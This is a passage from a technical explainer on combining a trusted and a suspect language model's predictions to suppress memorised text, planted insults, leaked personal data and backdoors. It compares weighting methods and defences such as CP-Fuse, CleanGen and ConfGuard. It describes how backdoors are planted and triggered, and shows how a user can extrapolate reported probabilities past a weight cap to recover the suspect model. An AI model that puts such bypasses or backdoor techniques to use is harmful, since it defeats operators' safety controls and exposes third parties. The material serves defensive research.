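so tuning means deciding how far to move from the trusted model's logits towards the suspect model's.

Suppose the operator can use some score to find the slopes g₁ and g₂, the rates at which a loss rises with the suspect weight and the trusted weight. Let α = 0.7, g₁ = 1.0, g₂ = 0.2, and the step size η = 0.5. The suspect weight should fall, and three common methods lower it while keeping the two weights summing to one.

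The first is to tune the log-odds of the weight, θ = ln(α / (1 − α)). This can be any number, and converting it back with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) always gives a value between 0 and 1. An ordinary gradient step is

θ_new = θ − η · α(1 − α) · (g₁ − g₂)

The factor α(1 − α) appears because α changes slowly with θ when α is near 0 or 1. Here θ starts at 0.847 and falls by 0.5 × 0.21 × 0.8, or 0.084, to 0.763. The new α is 0.682.

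Exponentiated gradient is the second method. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η · slope) and divides by the new total. The suspect weight becomes 0.7 × e^(−0.5), or 0.425, and the trusted weight becomes 0.3 × e^(−0.1), or 0.271. They total 0.696, so the new α is 0.610. With two models, this is the same as subtracting η · (g₁ − g₂) from the log-odds, without the slowing factor. (When each model's own loss serves as its slope, this is the exponential-weights rule, which comes with guarantees on regret.)

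The third method takes an ordinary step in both weights, then projects the result back to the nearest valid pair. The step gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the suspect model and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the trusted one. These sum to 0.4, so each weight gets half of the missing 0.6, and α becomes 0.5. If this would leave a weight negative, that weight becomes 0 and the other becomes 1.

The same step size has a different effect in each method, so comparing their speed after one update isn't fair. Their behavior near the ends of the range matters more. The last column of the table swaps the slopes, so the loss falls as the suspect weight rises.

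| Method | From α = 0.7 | From α = 0.1 | From α = 0.9, slopes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step on the log-odds | 0.682 | 0.097 | 0.903 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.610 | 0.069 | 0.931 |
| Step and project | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |

Projection can set a model's weight to exactly zero, which is useful if the operator wants to remove the suspect model. But in the last column, a single update removes the trusted model and its veto. The other two methods never reach 0 or 1, except through rounding. If a weight does become exactly zero, projection can raise it again, but exponentiated gradient can't because it only multiplies the weight.

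The plain log-odds step recovers slowly. Suppose a run of good scores has pushed α to 0.99, and the slopes then return to 1.0 and 0.2. Projection gets α below 0.5 in three updates and exponentiated gradient in 12, but the log-odds step needs about 270 because α(1 − α) is only 0.01 at the start. Exponentiated gradient is therefore the better default for the suspect model's weight, because it can't remove the trusted model in one update and it responds reasonably quickly when the evidence changes.

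D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) use exponentiated gradient for a similar problem in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. They study an arithmetic mixture in which each component predicts the next token from a different earlier token. They prefer exponentiated gradient to ordinary gradient descent because it suits weights that are non-negative and sum to one. They also prove that one update from equal weights gives a first-order approximation to the best possible prediction.

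But keeping the weights valid doesn't ensure that they move in the right direction. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested methods for choosing the proportions of each kind of text in a language model's training data. Three existing methods used exponentiated gradient, so their proportions always summed to one. Yet none of the existing methods tested consistently beat equal proportions, and some results were up to 6.9 perplexity points worse. Chen and colleagues traced this to poor estimates of how each kind of text affected the loss. Their own method used the same kind of update with better estimates, and it beat equal proportions on all six datasets, by an average of 0.27 points. The study covered training data for small models, not weights for mixing two models' predictions, but a wrong estimate of the slope could move those weights in the wrong direction too.

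### Three or more models

With m models, requiring the weights to sum to one leaves m − 1 numbers to choose. An operator with one suspect and two trusted models chooses the suspect model's weight and how to split the remainder between the trusted models. Unlike in the two-model case, lowering the suspect model's weight doesn't determine the weight of each trusted model.

All three methods extend to more than two models. One score per model replaces the log-odds, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, so the operator can fix one score at zero. Exponentiated gradient keeps the same formula with more terms. Projection adds the same amount to every weight, and if any would be negative, it sets them to zero and spreads the correction over the others.

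The methods can differ in how they divide the suspect model's lost weight among the trusted models. For example, the suspect model might start with a weight of 0.5 and the trusted models with 0.3 and 0.2, with slopes of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 and the same step size. Exponentiated gradient gives 0.401, 0.359 and 0.240, which keeps the ratio between the trusted models at 1.5. Projection gives 0.233, 0.433 and 0.333, which lowers that ratio to 1.3 even though the trusted models have equal slopes.

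Abad and colleagues avoided the larger search when they combined three models with CP-Fuse. At each token, they solved the problem for every pair and used the pair with the smallest loss, giving the third model a weight of zero. This suited their test, in which each model had memorised different data. It would be risky with two suspect models and one trusted one, because the suspect models might resemble each other most, and the method would then leave out the trusted model.

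## Pick a starting weight from tests and user settings

An operator who wants a fixed α can choose one by measuring harm and quality at several weights. Li and colleagues did this for copied code, planted insults and personal data. Their results also show that a small test could easily be misleading.

### Planting harms in order to count them

Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to produce most of the material they planted in the larger models. For copyright, they made 300 code snippets with odd function names and rarely used libraries. For data poisoning, they made 300 questions and phrases paired with mildly insulting replies. For privacy, they invented 400 personal details, including email addresses, phone numbers and passwords.

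They then fine-tuned large public models by briefly continuing their training on this material. A penalty on changes to the parameters helped each model keep its ordinary abilities. Each trusted model was a smaller model from the same family that they did not fine-tune.

To measure harm, they gave the mixture the start of each planted item and drew 50 continuations. They then counted eight-token runs that matched the planted code or insult, and distinct personal details that leaked. They measured quality with standard tests. Pass@10 is the share of programming problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts, LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and SciQ consists of science exam questions.

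The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.2. The code columns are for CodeLlama 13B mixed with CodeLlama 7B, the insult columns for Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 7B, and the personal-data columns for Pythia 2.8B with Pythia 160M.

| Suspect weight α | Copied code (eight-token matches) | Pass@10 | Insults (eight-token matches) | LogiQA | Personal details leaked | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
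| 1 | 0.185 | 0.493 | 5.095 | 0.403 | 0.433 | 0.842 |
| 0.8 | 0.115 | 0.499 | 4.729 | 0.389 | 0.390 | 0.825 |
| 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.485 | 3.427 | 0.363 | 0.347 | 0.801 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.478 | 0.682 | 0.352 | 0.277 | 0.778 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.001 | 0.307 | 0.063 | 0.727 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.270 | 0 | 0.663 |

A weight of 0.6 removes 87% of the copied code and barely lowers pass@10, but it leaves two thirds of the insults and 80% of the personal-data leaks. At 0.2 the insults nearly disappear, but the mixture keeps only a little over a quarter of the suspect model's lead on LogiQA. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, the same mixture scores 0.762 against the suspect model's 0.763. How much a low weight hurts performance therefore depends on the task, so an operator should test the tasks that users bring.

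The code results make the method look better than it is, because CodeLlama 7B is nearly as good as CodeLlama 13B. Li and colleagues also mixed StarCoder 15.5B with the much weaker StarCoder 3B. With that pair, a weight of 0.6 reduced pass@10 from 0.474 to 0.404 and left the number of four-token matches unchanged at 0.042, though a broader measure based on the structure of the code fell by a third. The fine-tuned StarCoder reproduced very little of the planted code even before mixing, so there was little verbatim copying to remove.

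### From a tolerated harm to a weight

These sweeps suggest a simple procedure:

1. For each harm, choose a measure and the highest acceptable level before running any tests.
2. Measure the trusted model alone. If it already exceeds a limit, find a better trusted model.
3. Raise α from 0 in small steps, and for each harm note the last weight before the measured level first exceeds its limit.
4. Start with the smallest of these weights, and check that the quality there is acceptable.

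Suppose one pair of models behaved as in the table, and the operator's limits were 0.03 for copied code, 0.2 for insults and 0.1 for personal data. The limit on copied code would allow a weight of 0.6. The limit on insults would allow 0.3, since a finer sweep by Li and colleagues found a count of 0.125 at that weight. The limit on personal data would allow only 0.2, and the starting weight is the lowest of the three. Averaging them would give about 0.37, which is close to 0.4, where leakage of personal data is nearly three times its limit.

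The second step matters because a trusted model can fail the test too. When Li and colleagues repeated the personal-data test with Llama 2, the trusted model alone scored 0.290, although it had never seen the invented details. It may have guessed some of them, such as an email address built from the name in the prompt. No weight they tried brought the score near a limit of 0.1. An operator could instead limit how far the score exceeds the trusted model's. With an allowed excess of 0.05, this pair would pass at a weight of 0.2, where it scored 0.297, and fail at 0.3, where it scored 0.420.

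### Test the weight that will be used

A small change in the weight can change the harm sharply. In the earlier three-token example, the geometric mixture has a 21% chance of producing a token like A eight times in a row when α is 0.9, a 2.4% chance when α is 0.75, and about a 0.001% chance when α is 0.5.

It is therefore unsafe to estimate harm by drawing a straight line between two tested weights. An operator who had tested the insults only at 0.8 and 0.4 would predict a count of 2.71 at 0.6, but the measured count was 3.43. For personal data in the Llama 2 pair at a temperature of 0.5, a line between 0.4 and 0.2 predicts 0.50 at a weight of 0.3, but the measured value was 0.61. Elsewhere the line overestimates harm, predicting 0.34 for insults at 0.3, where the measured count was 0.125. Without a test, the operator can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

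Lowering the suspect model's weight, α, may also fail to reduce leakage over most of its range. At a temperature of 0.8, leakage from the Llama 2 pair was 0.673 with the suspect model alone and 0.690 at α = 0.4. The rise is small and could be chance, but leakage shows no sign of falling until α drops below 0.4.

The test should use the same temperature as the system in use. With Pythia at a weight of 0.2, personal-data leakage was 0.063 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.247 at a temperature of 0.8, so that weight would meet a limit of 0.1 at the lower temperature but more than double it at the higher one. Code copying fell as the temperature rose. The two results probably differ because the personal-data measure counts distinct details found over many attempts, and more varied attempts reveal more of them.

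How firmly the suspect model has memorised the material matters even more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 13B on the insults for 25 steps and another for 75. At a weight of 0.8, the eight-token count was 0.191 for the 25-step copy and 4.729 for the 75-step copy. A limit of 0.2 on that count would allow a weight of 0.8 for the first copy but only 0.3 for the second, with the same pair of models and the same planted text.

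### Allow for luck

Even a careful sweep can pick too high a weight by chance. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers, the true rate at some weight is 6%, and the operator tests 100 prompts. That weight will pass 44% of the time. A sweep may test several weights that are slightly too high, and choosing the largest weight that passes favours those that passed by chance. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias for the general problem of moving from a safe policy to a more capable but untested one.

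To fix this, they start the search from the safe end and accept a setting only if every safer setting also passes, which is why the procedure above raises α from 0. They also add a margin. In conformal risk control, the older method they extend, the margin amounts to adding one imaginary test with the worst possible result. With 300 prompts and a limit of 5%, that allows 14 harmful answers instead of 15.

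The margin is so small because the guarantee covers the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the weight chosen from any one test can still be too high. For harms that don't fall steadily with the setting, the proof also assumes that changing one test case would not change the chosen setting much. It makes sense to test the chosen weight again on prompts held back from the first test. Even zero failures on 300 independent items is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

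Prinster and colleagues estimate the risk of new settings without running them, by reweighting outputs from the safe policy. This method would work poorly for memorised text, because a trusted model almost never writes the memorised passage. Its outputs therefore contain hardly any information on how often the mixture would write it, and the operator has to run the mixture to find out.

### What planted harms leave out

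Li and colleagues trained harmful text into their models through brief fine-tuning at the end of training. Real models usually pick up such text during their main training, sometimes from many copies of the same passage. Nobody has shown that the same weights suppress text learned in these two ways equally well.

Their trusted models were also closely related to the suspect ones. A trusted model built only from carefully chosen data would also disagree with the suspect model about many harmless things, so a low weight would probably reduce quality more than it does in the table.

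They also knew which prompts to try. An operator can test for well-known books or for records that people have asked to have removed, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger won't show up in a sweep at any weight. The models in the experiments date from 2023. The weights in the table are reasonable starting points for testing a newer pair, but poor settings to use without testing.

### Dials that users set

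A service can also let each user choose the mix. Two papers from 2024 describe ways to do this for models with different alignment training, and both use the geometric mixture.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from a common form of alignment training. It rewards a model for answers that people prefer, with a score r, and penalises it for departing from the reference model it started as. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result is

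p_aligned(y) ∝ p_reference(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Training with a different penalty, β / λ, would multiply the exponent by λ. Since exp(r / β) is proportional to p_aligned / p_reference, we can write that other model without training it:

p(y) ∝ p_reference(y)^(1 − λ) · p_aligned(y)^λ

A single aligned model therefore replaces a series of models with different penalties, and λ can differ between users or tasks. The equation is exact for whole answers, but Liu and colleagues approximate it token by token.

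In the paper's example, a user asks for help making a fake credit card. The output lists steps when the weight λ is 0 and warns that this is a crime when λ is 1. At 1/6, the answer opens by condemning criminal activity, then gives a general overview of how to do it. As λ rises, the tone improves before the content does, so an operator who judges a setting by its disclaimers will set λ too low.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several models, each trained from the same reference model for one objective. The user gives each objective a weight, and the program combines the models in a geometric mixture with those weights. Each model is the reference model multiplied by its own reward term. Because the weights sum to one, the mixture also includes the reference model exactly once, and the rewards add up in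 the proportions the user chose.

Users can't easily predict results from the proportions, however. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with one trained for safety and one trained for general answer quality. With equal weights, the mixture solved 22% of the problems in a coding test, fewer than any of the three models alone. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, it solved 45%, more than any of them.

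In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same idea to other kinds of system. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with a small adapter in front of the original layers and mixes the logits from the two routes. Its dial moves a 7-billion-parameter model between fast and slow reasoning. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts Liu and colleagues' dial to diffusion models, which generate their output by removing noise in many small steps. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the dial is a line of text in the prompt, such as an instruction to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful.

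Putting the setting in the prompt requires only one model, but no equation links the number to the output. Shi and colleagues warn that such methods depend on the model generalising correctly to settings it has not seen. These methods are also poorly suited to enforcing a safety limit, because anyone who can write in the prompt can try to change the number. Text in the prompt cannot change an α set in the program that combines the logits.

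### What the number on the dial means

A user who sets a dial to 50% will probably expect half the effect. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) shows why that expectation can be wrong in a related system, which generates several possible next steps and chooses between them by a weighted sum of scores. They prove that a scorer's influence is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. If two scorers have equal weights but one has three times the other's spread, that one has 75% of the influence. They correct this by rescaling each scorer's scores to the same spread before adding them.

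Mixed logits have a similar problem, since a confident model with widely spread logits moves the output more than an unsure one at the same weight. But rescaling the logits would change each model's temperature from one token to the next, which could weaken the trusted model's veto. It is simpler to label each position on the dial with the harm and quality the operator measured there. Prinster and colleagues point out more generally that people want to specify an outcome, such as a tolerable level of risk, but most methods require a technical setting whose effect users have to discover by trial and error.

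Users won't learn much about the risk from ordinary use either. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares answers under different weights for harmlessness and helpfulness. When asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model refused outright with harmlessness at 0.8, and with equal weights it refused but offered to write a romantic scene. On a harmless request for personal advice, the recommendations stayed the same and mainly the tone changed. Someone who tries different settings on everyday questions could reasonably conclude that a high one is safe.

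### Who may turn the dial, and how far

The program should reject any α outside the range from 0 to 1, even though the formula for the geometric mixture still works. Above 1, the trusted model's weight is negative, so the mixture favours tokens that are unlikely under that model. In the three-token example, an α of 1.5 raises the probability of A from 0.900 under the suspect model alone to 0.996. Shi and colleagues tried such weights on a pair of models, one trained to give better answers and one to give safer answers. With weights of 2 and −1, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96, and with 5 and −4 it fell to −14.88. At the last setting, the mixture enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house.

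A weight below 0 moves the mixture away from the suspect model and can make the output incoherent. Liu and colleagues allow λ to exceed 1, which gives their unaligned model a negative weight. At a λ of 10, the warning about fake credit cards began to lose coherence.

Within the valid range, the choice of setting should depend mainly on who bears the harm. A user who wants a fake credit card gains from a high setting, while banks and shops bear the losses. A user who extracts a novel or somebody's home address also gains while someone else is harmed. Shi and colleagues define the best answer as the one that maximises the rewards as the user weights them, so a user who gives harmlessness a weight of zero removes everyone else's interests from the calculation. That definition suits a choice between, say, humour and helpfulness, but it gives no reason to let a user accept a risk on another person's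 behalf.

A sensible rule is to let users lower α freely, since they lose only quality, but raise it only up to a cap. The operator sets the cap with the testing procedure above, based on harms to other people. Users can have more say over harms that fall mainly on themselves, such as a planted insult. A planted security flaw in code that the user later publishes would count as a harm to others.

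The operator has to test the service at the cap, because anyone who wants a harmful answer will choose the highest setting available. An average over the settings ordinary users choose would understate the risk. If some customers, such as a company's own researchers, get a higher cap, the safety of that cap depends on how well the operator controls access to their accounts.

A cap also fails if the service reports token probabilities along with its answers. The mixed logits lie on a straight line between the two models' logits, so a user who has the trusted model's probabilities can extend the line to recover the suspect model's. The user can get the trusted model's probabilities by setting the dial to 0 or from a public copy of the model. In the three-token example, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's is −4.08 at a weight of 0 and −0.83 at 0.5. The difference is 3.25, and adding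 twice that to −4.08 gives 2.42, the suspect model's log-ratio. By repeating this at every token, a user could run the suspect model at full weight without setting the dial above 0.5.

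## Change the weight while an answer is being written

A fixed α gives the suspect model the same influence over every token, even though most tokens carry no risk and a few carry a lot. A program can instead change the weight as the answer grows. The simplest method changes it at a set position. Other methods adjust it based on the probabilities that the two models assign to the text so far or to the next token.

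### Start with the suspect model, then switch

Li and colleagues reasoned that copied text and planted answers become a threat only once they reach a certain length. They therefore set α to 1 for the first two tokens and to 0 for the rest, and tested this schedule on the Llama 2 pair with the planted insults. The table compares the schedule with a fixed weight and with each model alone, at a temperature of 0.2 where a temperature applies. PIQA is a multiple-choice test of physical common sense.

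| | Suspect model alone | Two-token schedule | Fixed α of 0.2 | Trusted model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (four-token matches) | 6.216 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Insults (eight-token matches) | 5.095 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0 |
| LAMBADA | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.749 |
| LogiQA | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.307 | 0.270 |
| SciQ | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| PIQA | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

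The schedule removes over 99% of the eight-token matches and doesn't seem to hurt performance. A fixed weight of 0.2 removes slightly more, but it lowers the LogiQA score, as described earlier.

The quality scores are weaker evidence than they look. A LAMBADA answer is a single word, and a LogiQA answer is a choice between options. The suspect model has probably determined both before the trusted model writes anything, which would explain why the schedule's scores equal the suspect model's to three decimal places. On PIQA, the two models' scores are so close that no schedule could lower the score much.

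In a 200-token answer, the trusted model would write 198 tokens, so the quality would probably be close to the trusted model's. Li and colleagues could have tested this on the programming problems, where they generated 650 tokens for each problem, but they report the schedule only for the insults.

The schedule also gives no protection during the first two tokens. If an attacker has planted the answer "No" to a question about whether two medicines are dangerous together, the harmful answer gets through in full.

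### Give less weight to the model that has dominated

CP-Fuse, the algorithm by Abad and colleagues for two models trained on separate protected works, sets the weight from the whole answer so far. Let h be the answer so far, p the distribution the program will use for the next token, and p₁ and p₂ the two models. For each model i, define

D_i = KL(p ‖ p_i) + ln( p(h) / p_i(h) )

The first term measures how far the next token's distribution departs from model i. The second measures how much more probable the text already written is under the combined system than under model i. At every token, the program takes these steps:

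1. It adds up the log-probabilities that each model has given to the tokens in h.
2. It searches for the p that makes the larger of D₁ and D₂ as small as possible. The best p is a geometric mixture with weights that sum to one, as derived earlier.
3. It chooses the next token from p, adds it to h and starts again.

Abad and colleagues prove that this search has one of two outcomes, a result they call the balancing property. Usually D₁ and D₂ come out equal. They differ only in the log-probability that each model gives to the answer including its next token, so the extended answer is then equally probable, on average, under both models. But if one model has dominated too strongly for any mixture to restore the balance, the other model writes the next token alone.

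Suppose that at every step the suspect model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the trusted model gives them 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40, as in the earlier example. CP-Fuse would then set these weights:

| Answer so far | Suspect weight for the next token | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| A | 0 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.01 |
| A, B, B | 0.52 | 0.26 |
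| B | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| B, B | 1 | 0.90 |

After a single A, the answer is 90 times as probable under the suspect model as under the trusted one, so the weight shifts to the trusted model. It stays there until the answer contains enough tokens that are more probable under the trusted model to even out the two probabilities. A mixture with a fixed weight of 0.5 would give A a probability of 0.236 at every step, whatever came before, so it would be far more likely to continue a copied passage.

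To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models, training each model for 50 passes over its own set of 3,000 texts so that it could recite them. They then gave the mixture the start of those texts and measured how many characters it copied exactly, averaging over the worst 5% of cases. The table shows the results for the first set of each kind.

| Text | Model trained on it | Model not trained on it | Fixed equal weights | CP-Fuse |
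|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics abstracts | 1,398 | 42 | 342 | 56 |
| Python code | 1,470 | 43 | 273 | 70 |
| Stories | 1,316 | 26 | 37 | 28 |

CP-Fuse copies only slightly more of a text than a model that has never seen it. Its longest exact copy from any abstract was 73 characters, while fixed weights produced one of more than 500. But on stories, fixed weights did nearly as well as CP-Fuse, so adapting the weight matters much more for some kinds of text than for others.

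On Python code, the two methods differ more than the character counts indicate. JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code, scored the fixed-weight output 1.00, the same as the output of the model that had memorised the code, and scored CP-Fuse's output 0.03. Fixed weights shortened the exact copies but left the code recognisable.

The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the paper by Abad and colleagues swaps the fixed-weight figures, giving 273 characters for abstracts and 342 for code, and reports 94 for CP-Fuse on abstracts. In both versions, the fixed-weight mix copies roughly three to six times as much as CP-Fuse on abstracts and code.

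The quality scores, which cover code and stories but not abstracts, hardly changed. CP-Fuse solved 47% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 43% and 42% for the two original models. In another test, it solved 28%, compared with 29% and 28%. Its stories scored 2.17 out of 5 for fluency, the same as the original models' stories. Copying also stayed low when Abad and colleagues prompted CP-Fuse with longer and longer openings of memorised stories, a common way to extract training data.

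### Why balance is the wrong aim with one trusted model

CP-Fuse assumes that no protected work is in both training sets. Each model is then suspect for the works in its own training set and trusted for those in the other's. A popular poem quoted on thousands of websites would probably break this assumption. Both models would assign it a high probability, neither would appear to dominate, and nothing would cause the program to change the weight. Abad and colleagues leave to future work the case where the assumption only partly holds.

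CP-Fuse's symmetry is a weakness when one model is trusted and only the other is suspect, as the last two rows of the example show. When the answer opens with B, a harmless token that the trusted model favours, the program raises the suspect model's weight to 0.75 to restore the balance. After a second B, the next token comes from the suspect model alone, and A has a probability of 0.90.

Text that the trusted model rates as likely is what the operator wants, so it shouldn't increase the suspect model's control. It would be safer to correct α only downward, when the suspect model has dominated, and never raise it above the operator's cap. He and colleagues' budget limits only divergence from the trusted model, although it too saves unused allowance from low-risk tokens for later use.

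### Why confidence is a poor guide to trust

Other methods give more influence to whichever model is more certain of the next token. *Beyond Single Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called adaptive token ensemble decoding. It measures each model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. It starts with the most certain model and adds the others in order of certainty. Each time it adds a model, it tries weights between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that gives the combined prediction the lowest entropy. The weights sum to one and change at every token.

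The method is designed for models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. On a test with questions about whether an object is present, it raised accuracy by 4.2% to 6.3% over the individual models. Certainty is a reasonable guide here because a model is often uncertain when it mentions an object that isn't in the image.

A model is confident when it recites memorised text. In the three-token example, the suspect model's prediction has an entropy of 0.38 nats and the trusted model's has 0.72. Any mixture of their logits has a higher entropy than the suspect model alone, so this method would set α to 1. That would give A its full probability of 0.90 and remove the trusted model's influence just when the operator needs it.

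Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *ConfGuard* that models produce planted text with unusual confidence. They point out that if an attacker poisons a tenth of 10,000 training examples with the same sentence, three passes over the data train the model on that sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times. The model then gives every token of the planted sentence a very high probability, a pattern they call sequence lock. Ordinary text also has near-certain tokens, but less certain ones interrupt them.

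Their detector raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 97% to 99% of planted outputs on three datasets, averaged over five attacks, and wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of clean ones. With Qwen 2.5 7B, false alarms reached 19% on one dataset, which they suspect resembles Qwen's training data. The planted outputs were all fixed strings, such as a web link or a command that downloads a malicious script. An attacker who plants an opinion in many different wordings would probably leave a fainter pattern.

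So a long run of near-certain tokens from the suspect model is, if anything, a reason to lower its weight. But confidence alone can't distinguish a memorised chapter from a standard legal clause or the digits of pi.

Some confidence-based methods keep part of the veto. *AdaFuse* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to decide how much a model may write before the others check it. If the gap in probability between the model's top two tokens at the start of a word is large enough, the model may continue, up to three words. If the gap is small, the program explores several alternatives for the next word. It then scores every proposal by its average negative log-probability per token under each model, weighting the models equally, and keeps the one with the lowest score.

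If A and B are whole words, A scores 2.36 and B scores 1.53, so B is chosen for its lower score even though the suspect model gives A a high probability. For single tokens, this means picking the most probable token under the equal-weight geometric mixture, so the trusted model can still block a token by giving it a very low probability.

Yun and colleagues use a shortcut that shows how the arithmetic average loses that protection. Their program accepts a token without further averaging if its mean probability across the models exceeds one half. With two models, a token that the suspect model gives a probability of 0.995 is accepted if the trusted model gives it just over 0.005. Their tests measured accuracy, and for that purpose the shortcut saves time without changing which token is chosen.

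### Replace tokens that only the suspect model finds likely

Comparing the models' probabilities for the chosen token gives a better signal than the suspect model's confidence alone. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, use a suspicion score:

s = p_suspect(y) / p_trusted(y)

Their program normally lets the suspect model write, so α is 1. If a token's score reaches 20, the program replaces it with one from the trusted model, so α is 0 for that token. To save time, the suspect model writes four tokens at a time and the trusted model scores them in a single pass. If one fails, the program also discards those after it and resumes from the replacement.

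In the three-token example, A's score is 90 and the other two tokens score well below 1. The suspect model draws A 90% of the time. When it does, the trusted model draws again and produces A with probability 0.01, so the final probability of A is 0.009, slightly less than under the trusted model alone. Every B or C the suspect model draws stays in the answer.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen on models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Without a defence, the five attacks succeeded on 20% to 77% of test queries. With it, none succeeded on more than 3%. Helpfulness scores on MT-bench, a standard test of chat answers, fell by at most 0.04 points, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. Thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 50 all kept attack success at or below 4%.

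Li and colleagues also tried ordinary speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. It did little against four of the five attacks, which is unsurprising because the method is designed to reproduce the large model's output distribution faster, and here the large model had the backdoor. To get both speed and safety, they suggest drafting with the trusted model and using the mixture, instead of the suspect model, to decide which tokens to accept.

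CleanGen can work with a second model that is not perfectly clean. When Li, Xu and colleagues used one that a different attacker had compromised, the attacks still succeeded at most 5% of the time. Like CP-Fuse, the method mainly requires that the two models not share the same harm. However, the second models had 7 or 13 billion parameters and the backdoored ones had 7 billion, so replacement tokens came from a model at least as large as the backdoored one. That makes quality easier to preserve than with a small trusted model.

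ConfGuard's tests suggest that this matters. Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector that flagged a query if CleanGen's answer differed too much in meaning from the model's normal answer. The detector flagged 2% of clean queries in a set of open-ended chats but 54% in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The researchers suspect the two models differed too much in size and training data. Replacing one token in a very short answer can also change its whole meaning. Generation took 2.4 times as long as normal, compared with 1.3 times in the original tests. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but the false alarms show a real drawback of replacing tokens whenever two models disagree.

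For memorised books, the more serious weakness is that the score is calculated for one token at a time. A probability can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 20, the program can't flag any token that the trusted model gives a probability above 0.05. Many words in an ordinary sentence are at least that predictable. Suppose that at every step of a 20-token passage, the suspect model gives the next word 0.95 and the trusted model gives it 0.05. The score is always 19, so the program never intervenes and recites the passage 36% of the time. If a single alternative token has all the remaining probability at each step, an equal-weight geometric mixture recites the passage about once in a million attempts.

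Multiplying the scores over several tokens would expose such a passage, since two scores of 19 give a product of 361. CP-Fuse similarly compares the two models' probabilities for the whole answer so far. CleanGen does not combine scores across tokens, and its experiments tested planted backdoors, not memorised works.

### Later methods

Decayed Contrastive Decoding needs no second model, so the operator does not have to find a trusted one. According to *Rethinking Reasoning*, a 2025 survey of backdoors in reasoning models, it compares the final layer's prediction with those of intermediate layers and reduces the probability of tokens that the final layers amplify. It works only if the backdoor acts mainly in the final layers.

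*SpecGuard* (2026) uses the large suspect model's accept and reject decisions in speculative decoding as a warning signal. The chance that the suspect model accepts a drafted token depends on how much the two models' distributions overlap. In the three-token example, the overlap is only 0.11, so the suspect model would reject 89% of the trusted model's drafted tokens. A service that already uses speculative decoding gets this signal without running either model again.

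SpecGuard evaluates the query as a whole, so it doesn't choose a weight for each token. An operator could respond to an alarm by discarding the answer and letting the trusted model write a new one. SpecGuard's tests cover four backdoors, models of up to 32 billion parameters, and attempts to hide an attack by padding the response. The paper also proves that the attacker faces a tradeoff, because a backdoor that changes the output more strongly is easier to detect.

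## Set the weight from a limit on divergence from the trusted model

Anchored Decoding (He et al.) sets the suspect model's weight, α, from a divergence budget. At each token, it finds the highest α that the token's limit allows.

### From a limit to a weight

Suppose the limit for the next token is k_t nats. Among the distributions within that limit, the program wants the one closest to the suspect model:

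minimise KL(p ‖ p_suspect), subject to KL(p ‖ p_trusted) ≤ k_t

We can solve this with multipliers, as in the earlier derivation, using a non-negative λ for the limit and μ for the requirement that p sums to one. Setting the derivative for each token y to zero gives

ln p(y) − ln p_suspect(y) + 1 + λ · (ln p(y) − ln p_trusted(y) + 1) + μ = 0

Collecting the terms in ln p(y) gives

(1 + λ) · ln p(y) = ln p_suspect(y) + λ · ln p_trusted(y) + constant

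Dividing by 1 + λ and exponentiating gives

p(y) = p_suspect(y)^(1/(1+λ)) · p_trusted(y)^(λ/(1+λ)) / Z

This is the geometric mixture with α = 1/(1 + λ), and its exponents sum to one for every λ. The multiplier λ sets the penalty on divergence. When λ is zero, the mixture is just the suspect model, and as λ rises, α falls towards 0.

The table shows the divergence from the trusted model at each weight in the earlier three-token example, where the suspect model gives the harmful token A a probability of 0.90 and the trusted model gives it 0.01.

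| Suspect weight α | λ | Probability of A (harmful) | KL from trusted model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.236 | 0.57 |
| 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.627 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 3.83 |

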